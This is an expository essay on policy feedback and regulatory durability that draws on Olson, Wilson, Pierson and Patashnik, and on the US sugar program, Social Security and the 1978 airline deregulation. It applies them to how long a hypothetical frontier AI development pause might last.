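# Policy feedback and the durability of reforms that impose concentrated costs, applied to a frontier AI pause

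## Why are reforms with concentrated costs hard to pass and hard to keep?

A limit on factory smoke costs a few factory owners a large sum each and gives the many people downwind slightly cleaner air. Political scientists call the owners' loss a concentrated cost and the neighbours' gain a diffuse benefit. Much of modern environmental, consumer and safety law follows this pattern. Legislatures rarely pass such laws. Some are later repealed, some are weakened by poor enforcement, and others stand for decades. A law that halted the development of more powerful AI systems would, with some qualifications, fit the same pattern. How long it lasted would depend partly on whether anyone acquired a strong reason to defend it. This process is called policy feedback, meaning the effect of an existing policy on later politics.

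### Stakes per head

The usual starting point is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the economist Mancur Olson, which argues that people do not act together just because they share an interest. Lobbying takes time and money, but a favourable law benefits every member of the group, even those who did nothing. Each member therefore does best by leaving the work to others, which economists call free riding. The problem is mild in a small group with large stakes. If a campaign costs C and is worth V to the whole group, a member who receives a share s of the gain will pay for the entire campaign alone whenever sV exceeds C. In a group of millions, s is usually far too small for that. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) describes the standard application to clean air, in which millions of people each stand to gain a little, while the costs fall on a modest number of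 companies that already have their own organisations.

American sugar policy shows how widely the stakes can differ between a small group and the general public. The federal government restricts imports and props up the domestic price, and in 2022 US buyers paid about twice the world price. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Sugar Program* (2023), estimated the cost to consumers at roughly $3 to $10 a person. Producers gained $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year, or between $100,000 and $190,000 for each of about 14,000 sugar farms. Both figures are rough, because GAO assumed that processors pass their whole gain on to farmers and based the consumer figure on modelling it did in 2000. But no plausible correction closes the gap between the gain per farm and the cost per person, which is at least ten thousand to one. The largest 1 percent of farms, about 140, planted a quarter of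 the acreage. If the gain follows acreage, each of those farms collects something like $2.5 million a year or more, enough to employ a lobbyist without contributions from other growers.

Based on its review of the research, GAO estimates that the US sugar program costs the economy about $1 billion a year on balance. Yet the program has kept its present structure since 1981, and in 2025 Congress raised the loan rate that acts as a price floor for raw sugar from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound, which the US Department of Agriculture described as the first meaningful increase in 40 years. Abolishing the program would be a reform with concentrated costs because the average sugar farm would lose a six-figure sum, while each consumer would gain at most the price of a sandwich.

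### Wilson's four types

The political scientist James Q. Wilson used this asymmetry to classify policies by whether their costs fall on a few or on many, and whether their benefits go to a few or to many. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's (1982) review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, sets out the four kinds of politics that result. Most of the examples in the table come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a draft textbook chapter by Charles Cameron of Princeton.

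| | Benefits go to many | Benefits go to a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on many** | Majoritarian politics: the creation of Social Security in 1935 | Client politics: the sugar program |
| **Costs fall on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics: the auto safety law of 1966 | Interest-group politics: workplace safety rules, with unions against employers |

In client politics the beneficiaries keep quiet, because publicity might rouse the people who pay. In interest-group politics neither side wins for good, and both keep trying to renegotiate. In majoritarian politics there is little organisation on either side, so much depends on what the public regards as a proper job for government. In entrepreneurial politics only the opponents are organised, so the supporters need what Wilson called a policy entrepreneur, an advocate for people who may not know they have a stake in the issue. Cameron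 argues that a program usually can't pass or survive when only its opponents have organised.

### How such reforms pass anyway

Some reforms with concentrated costs do pass. Wilson, in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975), counted four waves in which Congress created regulatory agencies and laws: 1887 to 1890, 1906 to 1915, the 1930s and the late 1960s. One wave coincided with a national crisis. In three, the president's party held extraordinary majorities in both houses at some point, and all but the earliest came after the rise of national mass media. Wilson concluded that a law threatening a single well-organised industry needs special circumstances, such as a crisis, a scandal, lopsided majorities, a vigorous president or a helpful press, and someone able to exploit them. He called this pattern "majoritarian" in 1975 and "entrepreneurial" in the 1980 book. Four waves are a small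 sample, and the list of favourable conditions is long enough that at least one would also be present in many years without a wave.

The auto safety law of 1966 fits better than most. Americans were then dying on the roads at more than twice today's rate per head, as Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* recounts. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued that a crash involves two collisions, first when the car hits something and then when the passengers hit the inside of the car, and that manufacturers could do something about the second. Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, General Motors hired detectives to look into his private life, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised to him before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the law later that year. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) notes that Wilson used auto safety as evidence that organised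 business can lose.

Nader put pressure on Congress without organising motorists. Melnick, drawing on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, explains that Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, and that journalists and rival candidates publicised those labels. After he had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing so again was enough to sway legislators. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee have recently restated the mechanism in *Billionaire Backlash*. According to Prospect's review, they argue that corporate scandals turn vague opinion into outrage and make it embarrassing, for a time, for legislators to side with the lobbyists.

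### What happens when attention moves on

Campaigners against an identifiable villain have little room for compromise, because a deal with the villain would spoil the moral appeal that unites their supporters. Wilson thought the resulting agencies therefore begin with a very broad mandate or a very strict standard, and sometimes both. He expected them to widen their reach, lag behind technical change and resist deregulation, partly out of organisational habit and partly because any regulation benefits somebody, intended or not, and those people will fight to keep it. He added that the American separation of powers protects old laws as well as obstructing new ones, because a repeal is itself legislation and has to clear the same hurdles.

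Marver Bernstein gave an older, more pessimistic account in his 1955 book on regulatory commissions, which Melnick summarises. He thought that agencies have a life cycle. Intense agitation produces the law, but then the public loses interest and politicians follow. Left alone with the industry, the commission comes to value good relations with it and finally gives in to it. Wilson and Bernstein could both be right about the same agency, since it may keep its statute and budget long after it has stopped constraining the industry.

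Bernstein's cycle was not inevitable, though. Melnick points out that the reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew the theory and tried to prevent the cycle by writing laws with detailed rules, strict deadlines and rights for citizens to sue. Environmental groups, which should barely exist by Olson's reasoning, relied on foundation grants, legal fees and small donations from people who wanted to save the rainforest. The Environmental Protection Agency stayed adversarial and its rules grew stricter. Melnick credits the drafting only in part, because Congress, the courts and the press had also changed in ways that helped.

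### Capture, and a middle position

George Stigler, an economist at Chicago, had offered a simpler account in 1971. He treated regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians with money, jobs and help at elections, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Industries want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, handicaps on rival products and fixed prices. In his account, regulation usually serves the industry from the start. His evidence was modest. He found, for example, that states set tighter limits on trucks where railways ran shorter routes and so competed with trucks more directly. Later critics replied that thinly populated states would have both long rail hauls and less reason to fear heavy trucks. Within a decade of his article, Congress had also deregulated airlines and trucking, and industry faced many new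 environmental laws that it plainly did not want.

Wilson thought capture described client politics fairly well, but not regulation in general. DeLong reports Wilson's remark that a single explanation of regulatory politics is about as useful as a single explanation of disease. On Stigler's view, laws that impose concentrated costs should be very rare, and when one does exist, some firms are probably profiting from it. Wilson thought such a law could pass because of particular circumstances at the time, and that it might or might not last.

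Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, wrote Stigler's argument as algebra and ended up somewhere between the two. His regulator wants the largest possible majority,

M = n·f − (N − n)·h,

where n of the N voters benefit, f is the net probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator, and h is the net probability that a loser opposes. Support rises with the gain per head and opposition with the loss per head. The regulator therefore stops where one more dollar of transfer would cost as much in opposition as it earns in support, which is always short of what the winners would like. Peltzman was mostly thinking of industries as winners, but the algebra also works with firms as the losers. It then follows that a regulator has reason to go easier on the firms whenever the public grows less responsive to what it is getting, without anyone having captured anything.

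### Objections to the typology

Wilson's scheme assumes that an observer can tell who gains and who loses. Peter Schuck, as reported by DeLong, asked how it applies in the common case where nobody knows. Cameron objects that the distribution of costs and benefits results from politics and so cannot explain politics; he sorts policies by whether each side has organised. Gustavsson worries that a policy's category depends on what people take as the normal state of affairs. People debating a cut in a Swedish tax rate on higher incomes from 65 to 60 percent see it as favouring a few at the expense of the many. Compared with having no income tax, however, the 60 percent rate still takes from the few and gives to the many.

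Policies also move between the typology's cells. Pollution control began with unorganised beneficiaries, but Cameron now classes it as interest-group politics because environmental organisations confront the polluters. Together, these objections show that the typology cannot classify policies permanently, but they are weaker objections to using it to describe where a fight stands at a given moment. Cameron advises supporters stuck in entrepreneurial politics to get out of it by organising the people who benefit. A law may also help to organise them. Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen* observed in 1983 that, on the interest-group view, each new regulation tends to create interests whose survival depends on it.

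### Where a frontier AI pause fits

A frontier AI pause is a binding halt or cap on developing AI systems more capable than the strongest existing ones, which the industry calls "frontier" systems. It would last for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A voluntary pledge would not count, and people could keep using existing systems.

The costs of a pause would fall on a handful of developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on their investors, and on the companies that sell them chips and data centres. The benefit, a lower chance of serious harm from systems that people cannot yet control or keep out of the wrong hands, would be spread over everyone, including people not yet born, and nobody could identify the harm they had been spared. Cameron makes a similar point about the future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they don't know who they are. He classes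 defence against asteroids as majoritarian, since hardly anyone opposes it. A pause would also protect everyone, but it would have rich opponents, which puts it in the entrepreneurial cell.

A pause does not fit this pattern exactly. Users would also lose, because they would get better tools later. Each would lose little, but there are a great many of them, and developers can lobby in their name. Some workers would gain a lot. Translators and illustrators who would otherwise lose their jobs to the next generation of systems have a stake closer to the sugar farmer's than to the sugar consumer's, and some have unions, so a pause would also involve some interest-group politics. Schuck's objection is especially strong here, because people disagree about whether the danger is large enough for a pause to bring any benefit at all.

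Gustavsson's point about baselines also implies that the politics of a pause would change once it took effect. Enacting a pause would impose a large loss on a few companies. Once it is in force, the debate is about lifting it, which would give those companies a large gain and spread the added risk thinly over everyone else. That is client politics, the same category as the sugar program. The hurdles that Wilson described would still protect a pause that only a new statute could end, but not one that expired on a fixed date or that an official could waive.

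### Repeal, erosion and survival

A reform can fail through repeal, when the legislature removes the law or its central provision, or through erosion, when the law stays in place but amendments, exceptions or weak enforcement take away its substance. A reform is durable only if its substance survives. If a pause ended because developers had met its conditions, it would have achieved its purpose, so its end would count as neither repeal nor erosion.

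A pause could erode without being repealed. A regulator could raise the capability threshold a little each year, exempt research models, or accept developers' own measurements of their models. Congress could leave the inspectors' posts unfunded. Opponents might well prefer erosion to repeal, since it spares legislators a vote that they would have to explain after the next accident. Erosion is also much harder to detect. A repeal has a date and usually a roll-call vote, but someone has to compare what the statute requires with what firms are doing to detect erosion. Counting only repeals therefore overstates how durable reforms are, because it treats cases like Bernstein's surrendered commission as reforms that lasted.

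## How can a law create its own defenders?

Erosion is hard to detect, so a reform is safer when someone has a lasting incentive to monitor it. In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described how a law can create groups with such an incentive. Studying the American tariff, he noticed that import duties foster industries that could not survive without them. Those industries become the "fighting legions behind the policy", while the losers adapt, run out of money to fight it, or go out of business. He suspected that nearly every policy has a similar effect, and his phrase "new policies create a new politics" became the motto of a research field.

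Schattschneider claimed that a law can strengthen its supporters and that it can weaken its opponents, and either effect could help it survive. But he drew both claims from a case of client politics, in which a few manufacturers gained and consumers paid. A law that imposes heavy costs on a few firms starts in the opposite position, with its opponents already organized. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy, therefore argues that supportive feedback is much less likely for this kind of regulation than for some welfare programs, the focus of much of the research.

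### Money, membership and access

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, grouped the scattered research under two mechanisms. Resource effects, in which he included incentives, change what people can do and what is in their interest to do. Interpretive effects change what they know and believe. Each can act on officials, organised groups or the general public, which gives six paths from a policy to later politics.

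| | Officials | Organised groups | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resource effects** | Administrative staff and skills | Benefits worth defending, reasons to join, funding, access to decision makers | Commitments that are costly to undo |
| **Interpretive effects** | Lessons from earlier policies | Lessons from earlier policies | Whether people notice an effect, and whom they credit or blame |

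Pierson thought researchers had done their best work on how the resources a law provides affect organised groups. They often found that people organised after the law passed. Union veterans of the American Civil War, for example, organised in earnest only after Congress had begun to make their pensions more generous, and then they demanded more.

A policy can also help a group overcome the free-rider problem that Olson described. One remedy is a selective incentive, a benefit that only members receive. In Sweden, the government let trade unions run the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a personal reason to join a union. Bo Rothstein compared countries and found that union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level where unions ran the funds. In the United States, gaps in public health coverage for the elderly created a market for the group now called AARP, which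 sold insurance to its members. People joined for the insurance, and retired Americans gained a lobby unmatched in other countries.

A law's losers can also organise in response to it. In the early 1970s Congress passed a series of regulations that applied across many industries. David Vogel found that executives became more aware of what they had in common and formed or revived bodies such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. A law aimed at a single industry avoids that reaction, although the few firms it affects need little help organising.

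Among the general public, resource effects work mainly through the commitments people make. After the Second World War, American housing and transport policy encouraged families and employers to settle in the suburbs. Once they had bought houses and built offices there, any policy that assumed a different way of living became far more disruptive than it would have been in 1945. Pierson calls this lock-in and takes the conditions for it from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. Lock-in is likely where starting costs are large, people improve with practice, each person gains more if others make the same choice, and people back whichever option they expect to win. The last condition implies that a law's survival is helped by a widespread belief that it will endure.

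### What people notice

To explain interpretive effects on the public, Pierson relied on Douglas Arnold's work on Congress. Arnold held that voters respond to a policy only if they notice a change in their lives (visibility) and can connect it to a government decision and to politicians they can reward or punish (traceability). Every extra step or delay between the law and its effect makes the effect harder to trace. A manufacturer knows what a tariff does for its profits, but a shopper who dislikes a price seldom thinks of trade policy. It also helps if the people affected already talk to each other, as the neighbours of a toxic dump do.

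Protective laws tend to fail both tests. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a broad coalition rarely forms around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even when the total benefit is very large.

Making a policy more visible also exposes its failures. When NASA chose a crewed shuttle over uncrewed alternatives, each flight attracted far more attention, which the agency's supporters hoped would strengthen its standing. The Challenger accident then drew the same public attention and damaged NASA's reputation.

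Officials and reformers also draw lessons from earlier policies, including lessons against repeating them. Hugh Heclo found that British and Swedish officials who had used social insurance against one risk tended to use it again for others. In the United States, Civil War pensions created a powerful veterans' lobby, but reformers of the early twentieth century saw the pensions as a scandal of political patronage, which made them wary of new federal social spending. Pierson considered learning a weak explanation in general, because people on opposite sides draw opposite lessons from the same events.

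### Social Security's slow start

Social Security, the American public pension, is the standard example of a law with powerful defenders, but it began without them. Congress passed it in 1935. Workers started paying the tax for it in 1937, but the first retirement benefits were not due until 1942, because President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to build up a reserve and spare future taxpayers. Patashnik and Zelizer recount in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that conservatives attacked the reserve as a temptation to overspend, and that the elderly got nothing in the meantime. A separate program of assistance for the elderly poor paid out at once and was proving more popular. The two programs served overlapping groups in the same years, so the contrast is good evidence that early payment helps a program win support, though they also differed in who qualified.

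In 1939 Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940, raised pensions relative to what retirees had paid in, and added benefits for surviving dependents. But the program's advocates still worried about its survival in the mid-1940s, and its own officials had to protect it from cuts during the war, when it had few pensioners to speak for it. In 1950 Congress made the benefits more generous again, which made the program much stronger than old-age assistance, and after that it began to sustain itself. The payments had to be large as well as prompt, and the process took fifteen years. We cannot separate the effect of these amendments from that of everything else that changed after the war by looking at one program's history.

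Once the pensions were substantial, several kinds of feedback helped protect them. Andrea Campbell showed that Social Security gave older Americans money and confidence in their political influence, and helped make them the most politically active age group. The funding method also made the system hard to replace, because current workers pay for current pensioners and a switch to private saving would require one generation to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson thinks this helped make privatisation infeasible for President Ronald Reagan. Britain had no mature earnings-related pension, because Conservative and Labour governments had kept changing the plan, so Margaret Thatcher was able to move a good deal of pension provision into private hands.

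### Two routes for reforms with diffuse benefits

Reforms that take privileges from an organised group for the sake of the general public often give each person only a small benefit, such as slightly cleaner air, rather than something like a pensioner's monthly cheque. Amending the law to deliver the benefit sooner will not make each person's share much larger. Patashnik and Zelizer therefore treat these reforms as a special problem. Public interest fades, as Bernstein had observed, just as the losing group is gathering resources to contest the reform again, and the direct beneficiaries rarely become an effective organised force.

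Reforms that impose concentrated costs can still become self-reinforcing. Patashnik and Zelizer cite airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act as examples. They think this typically happens when a reform either changes institutions in ways that favour general interests or channels substantial money to service providers, who then protect their income.

Institutional change means changing who decides or the rules they follow. An unorganised public cannot lobby an agency week after week, but it has less need to if the statute contains deadlines and rights to sue, as the environmental laws of the 1970s did. The most thorough change abolishes the body through which the losers used to get their way, as Congress did when it deregulated the airlines and closed the agency that had sheltered them from competition. More often, reformers add new rules but keep the old institutions, so the losers can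 try again through the same channels. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, for example, removed many tax breaks but did not change the procedures Congress had used to grant them.

Service providers are organisations paid to carry out a policy, such as auditors or inspectors. Each has a large stake in the policy, so Olson's problem largely disappears. Patients on Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes, have little political influence, but hospitals and insurers depend on its payments and state governors value it. Patashnik credits the program with helping to save the Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Barack Obama's health law. Medicaid is not a diffuse-benefit reform, because each patient gains a lot, but the same logic applies where beneficiaries are weak because each gains little.

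The weakness of this route is that providers want the work to continue whether or not it makes the public safer. A firm paid per inspection loses nothing if the standard drops but the inspections continue. Paying providers should therefore protect a law better against repeal than against erosion.

The two routes may not cover every case. Under the American program for trading acid-rain permits, power companies that polluted less than their allowance could save the unused permits for later. According to a National Academies report that draws on Patashnik, companies with saved permits had particularly strong reasons to want the system to continue. These defenders came from the industry that bore the costs. Patashnik and Zelizer synthesized other people's research and did not set out to test how often either route works.

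### Investment and alliances

The acid-rain program was one of six main cases in *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik 2008), a study of what happened to celebrated American reforms after they passed. The others concerned taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, health benefits for the elderly and government purchasing. Patashnik classified the results by how much groups had invested on the assumption that the reform would continue, and by whether the reform had changed the groups' identities and alliances. Investment here includes skills and business plans as well as equipment.

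A reform is vulnerable to erosion or reversal if groups have invested little in it. If they have invested heavily but still see themselves and their allies as before, the reform can become entrenched, since they will defend what they have built. A reform is most secure when groups have invested heavily and their old alliances have also broken up. It has then reconfigured politics, and the coalition that would have led a campaign for repeal no longer exists. Patashnik puts airline deregulation in this last category.

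Kamarck, in *Reinventing Reform*, a review of the book, applies the same contrast to the failures. Experts praised the tax and farm reforms, but neither changed the incentives that had led members of Congress to hand out favours. The purchasing reform shows that some parts of a law can last while others do not. Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's drive to modernise government, reports that officials kept their new credit cards for small purchases but went back to worrying mainly about procedure. Winning support among career staff favoured the reform's survival, as did abolishing a forum in which technology suppliers had contested contract awards (Kelman, 2008, *How to sustain reforms*).

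### Stacking the deck

If institutions matter this much, a winning coalition might write the right ones into the law. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast developed this idea, which political scientists call deck-stacking. Legislators know that they will leave office and that their successors may want something else, so they choose procedures that will keep favouring the interests behind the law after the coalition has dispersed. The environmental deadlines and rights to sue are examples.

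Patashnik and Zelizer accept that such choices can make a law more durable but doubt that they can lock in an outcome. One reason is that the losers usually help draft the law too, so it often contains procedures that work against each other. Another is that the theory treats preferences as fixed, although people change their minds as they see how a law works. Later legislatures can also undo what an earlier one designed.

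Changes made to win votes for a law can also weaken its later support. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was meant to test whether concentrating money on about a dozen distressed cities could break the cycle of poverty. By the time Congress passed it, places in 227 congressional districts were eligible, but the total budget had not grown. No city received enough to fight for, and within a few years the government had folded the program into another. Scheffler (2024) calls such choices "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" and uses them to help explain why several major provisions of the Affordable Care Act later disappeared.

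Even well-organised defenders with a lot to lose can be defeated when the state will not enforce the law. After the Civil War, Black Americans in the South won elections and built dense local organisations under the protection of Reconstruction, the federal effort to remake southern politics. When federal troops left and the courts were unsympathetic, white southerners used violence and new voting laws to force Black southerners out of politics.

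### Feedback that weakens a law

A law can also weaken its own political support. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that researchers had concentrated on self-reinforcing feedback, although self-undermining feedback is probably very common. They described three ways it arises. Organised groups may find that a policy costs them more than they expected. Ambitious politicians may draw voters' attention to its costs, which works well because people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Or new alternatives may appear, so that dropping the policy no longer means going back to the original problem.

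The Affordable Care Act suffered especially from the second of these. Some people lost insurance plans that did not meet the new standards, and the requirement to buy insurance was widely known, while several main benefits were three or four years away. Oberlander and Weaver (2015), in *Unraveling from Within*, judged the law's political foundations still shaky five years after it passed. Congress later removed a tax on expensive health plans, a board meant to control costs, and the requirement to buy insurance, but it kept the ban on charging sick people more, which the public had liked from the start.

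In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) used the same law to argue that analysts should ask both whether a policy can pass and whether it will last, and offered a checklist of risk factors and warning signs. In a later interview, Patashnik said trouble is especially likely when a policy's benefits are spread widely and its short-term losses are large for each loser. A frontier AI pause would fit that description closely. Patashnik also mentioned other dangers, including benefits that arrive late, passage by one party alone, reliance on state governments that may not cooperate, and activists who are too disappointed with a bill to defend it.

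He also advised legislators who must make some programs temporary to choose those that will quickly win a strong constituency, such as dental care for the elderly, because voters will insist on renewal. Programs with diffuse beneficiaries, he argued, should be as permanent as possible, or at least run for a decade. Statistical studies find that laws are most at risk during roughly that period. On this reasoning, a pause that lapsed after two or three years unless Congress renewed it would have the wrong design for a program with diffuse beneficiaries.

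### The missing failures

Campbell (2012), reviewing research on feedback among the public, objected that researchers had often selected cases in which feedback had appeared. Finding a devoted lobby behind each of ten long-lived laws would mean little if ten short-lived laws from the same years had lobbies just as devoted. Pierson had already admitted in 1993 that the evidence was illustrative and that nobody knew how common these effects were or when to expect them. He also doubted that researchers could predict the politics that would follow a policy by sorting policies into a few types, as Wilson did, because any one policy has several politically relevant features whose effects depend on the setting.

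His remedy was to compare different policies with the same goal. A government can raise farm incomes by buying surplus crops, supporting prices or sending farmers money, and if different lobbies grow up around the three methods, the design of the policy is probably responsible. Later researchers have also followed the same people over time. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler surveyed a panel of Americans from 2010 to 2014 as the Affordable Care Act took effect. They concluded that feedback does not always occur and that political conditions can offset it. Partisanship seems to be one such condition. *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* (2022) cites several studies in which partisanship weakened feedback, but all of them concern the Affordable Care Act.

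*Reforms at Risk* is less open to Campbell's objection because Patashnik included reforms that collapsed. But it covers only six prominent cases, and it leaves the direction of causation uncertain. Firms invest more readily in a policy they expect to last, so heavy investment may help keep a reform alive, or it may only show that well-informed people already expected the reform to last.

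## Why did airline deregulation survive?

Patashnik counts airline deregulation among the most secure reforms. It is a useful test of whether investment keeps a reform alive, because almost nobody foresaw the investments that later made it so hard to undo. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of that year phased out those powers and set a date for abolishing the Board. Congress has never restored the old system.

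### What the Board controlled

Congress set up this system in 1938, when airline executives and officials wanted protection from what they called destructive competition. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes rules that changed little over the next forty years. The sixteen national airlines of 1938 kept the routes they already flew, and the Board in effect never admitted another. An airline that wanted to enter a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. In 1958, one airline had at least 90 percent of the market on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together had that share on another 57. The Board also controlled fares and usually refused requests to offer discounts. Roger Noll and Bruce Owen, in the Cato Institute article on reform, recall that it even regulated the size of coach seats and the amount of meat in a sandwich.

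The Board had no power over flights within a single state, so California provided a comparison. In the mid-1960s the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $11.43, while Boston to Washington, only 59 miles farther, cost $24.65. The economist Theodore Keeler estimated that interstate fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 percent above the long-run cost of competitive service. Yet the airlines earned only ordinary profits. Unable to compete on price, they competed by flying more often, and by the early 1970s more than half of their seats were empty. Some of the money went to workers, whose wages regulation had raised by 10 to 15 percent, studies of pay after 1978 suggest. Passengers on busy routes also subsidized flights to small towns.

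The airlines therefore had less to lose than their high fares implied. Sugar growers can keep much of the money they get from the sugar program, but the airlines had spent most of their gain from regulation on flying half-empty planes. Regulation still protected them from new competitors, and they fought to keep that protection.

### How Congress overrode the airlines

Every trunk airline (big national carrier) except United opposed deregulation openly or tacitly, according to *Deregulation of the U.S. Airline Industry* (Walker, 2023). Airport authorities and aircraft manufacturers also opposed it (TR News, 2018). The unions feared competition from nonunion workers (U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission), and passengers had no organisation comparable to any of these groups.

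They did have a policy entrepreneur in Wilson's sense, Senator Edward Kennedy, who began investigating the Board in 1974 and held hearings early the next year. Stephen Breyer, a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, organised the hearings. Noll and Owen argue that a captured agency is an attractive target for a politician who owes the industry nothing, because attacking it publicly rallies the people it has hurt and spares them the work of organising. Inflation also helped, because members of Congress were looking for ways to lower prices and deregulation required little public money.

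The Civil Aeronautics Board began loosening its rules before Congress changed the law. Some of its staff had criticised its policies since the mid-1960s, and in 1975 they wrote a report that became a blueprint for reversing them. The Board's chairman approved discount fares in 1976, and his successor, the economist Alfred Kahn, went much further from 1977. By the time Congress voted, the airlines had lost much of the protection they were defending, at least while reformers ran the Board. Borenstein and Rose report that the industry's opposition splintered and then gave way. Senators of both parties sponsored the bill (Library of Congress 2022), and President Jimmy Carter signed it in October 1978.

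### A schedule for ending control

A later chairman could have reversed Kahn's reforms. The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* made that much harder, in steps. It first shifted the burden of proof to opponents of a new service, who had to show that it was against the public interest. In each of the next three years, an airline could claim one new route, and the Board had to grant it within sixty days unless the airline was unfit to fly it. An existing carrier could protect only one of its routes a year from these claims. Airlines could cut fares to as little as half of a benchmark level, or raise them up to 5 percent above it on routes they did not dominate.

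The Board's power over domestic routes then ended on the last day of 1981, its power over domestic fares a year later, and the Board itself at the start of 1985. None of this required another vote. Congress asked the Board to report by January 1984 on whether the public interest required its survival, which gave opponents of deregulation a last chance to save it. But later that year Congress passed the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984*, which moved the Board's remaining functions to the Secretary of Transportation. The 1978 law had also barred states from regulating the fares, routes or services of interstate airlines, so a carrier that lost federal protection could not turn to a state for it.

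Congress made promises to two groups that stood to lose from deregulation. One was small towns, which were guaranteed "essential air service". According to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, if an airline wanted to leave a town, the Civil Aeronautics Board looked for a replacement. Until it found one, the Board could make the airline keep flying for thirty days at a time, but had to cover its losses. The program was supposed to end in the 1980s, but Borenstein and Rose found it still running decades later and attributed this to political pressure.

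The promise to workers was more generous on paper. Employees with at least four years' service who lost their jobs or pay because of deregulation could receive monthly payments for up to six years, along with moving costs and compensation for selling a house at a loss. For ten years, the airlines that had operated under the Board also had to offer vacancies first to one another's laid-off workers.

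The payments depended on an appropriation that Congress never made. *Implementation* (Steiner, 1981), by an official who had worked on the program at the Department of Labor, lists other obstacles, including a lack of specific enforcement powers and a president who had publicly disavowed parts of the program. The department took five years to issue final hiring rules, and the airlines challenged them in court. In *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld nearly all of the rules but called the protection of workers "an unfulfilled promise". Congress repealed the whole program in 1998, according to a federal notice, *Airline Employee Protection Program*.

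Deregulation therefore survived without compensating the workers it hurt. This may be partly because their losses were hard to trace to deregulation. Airline representatives had told Congress that nobody could distinguish a worker who lost a job to deregulation from one who lost it to ordinary business conditions. In contrast, a town that loses its only airline can trace the loss to deregulation and complain to its representative in Congress.

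### New firms and new investments

Twenty-three airlines had flown jets under the Board, and Borenstein and Rose count forty-seven more that had joined them by 1984. These newcomers owed their interstate business to the law and resembled the defenders that Schattschneider had described, but most of them soon disappeared. Between 1984 and 1987, forty-eight airlines left the industry through merger or liquidation. Of the newcomers that had begun interstate service by 1984, seven were still operating in 1990. New entrants may have protected the reform in its first years, but apart from Southwest, a Texas airline that expanded across the country, few survived to protect it later.

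Change among the old airlines mattered more in the long run. Six of the original twenty-three still existed at the end of 2011 and together held 59 percent of the domestic market. Under the Board, most had flown point to point on the routes it awarded them. Once they could choose their own routes, they built hubs, central airports where passengers from many cities change planes. An airline that flies from one hub to twenty cities can sell tickets between 210 pairs of places with only twenty routes. Borenstein and Rose call the rapid switch to hubs perhaps the most unanticipated result of deregulation.

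American Airlines, which opposed the Act according to Walker, shows how far a firm's interests could shift. It led the industry into frequent-flyer schemes and built software that adjusted the price of each seat to demand. By the early 1990s the company estimated that the software added about $500 million a year to its revenue, or roughly 5 percent. At one point it had some 540,000 published fares, according to the Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation Confronting Paradoxes*. The software would be worth little to an airline whose fares a regulator fixed, and a hub would be worth less to one that needed permission for each route. An airline also faces little competition at its own hub, so hubs gave the large carriers a new source of the protection that the Board used to provide. Few people had expected hubs, so the airlines can hardly have built them because they had always expected deregulation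 to last. But they may have kept spending on them because the Board was visibly on its way out, so it remains unclear how far this spending helped deregulation last and how far it resulted from the expectation that it would.

Before the Board closed, a struggling airline could ask it for higher fares or a more profitable route, and the Board often gave lucrative routes to the weakest airlines. Afterwards, a struggling airline had to cut costs, merge or go to bankruptcy court. Of the six largest airlines in 2011, all but Southwest had filed for bankruptcy at least once. Most bankrupt airlines kept flying or merged into others with little disruption, and Borenstein and Rose found a significant loss of service only at medium-sized airports. So many failures might have led the public to demand regulation if they had regularly left passengers stranded.

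Airlines remained free to compete, but the average route later lost some of the competition it had gained by 1986. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of each firm's market share, so a monopoly scores 1 and two equal rivals score 0.5. The average route's score fell from about 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986, then rose to about 0.46 by 2008 to 2011. Borenstein and Rose attribute some of the rise to hubs and loyalty schemes and some to lenient merger policy.

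### The tests it passed

By the late 1990s, a U.S. Senate committee was describing growing concern about competition, fares and service to small communities, and said it had held numerous hearings. Yet in 2017 Van Doren and Firey wrote that there was no movement to bring back the Civil Aeronautics Board. Both work for the Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, but nobody disputes that Congress has passed no law to restore the Board.

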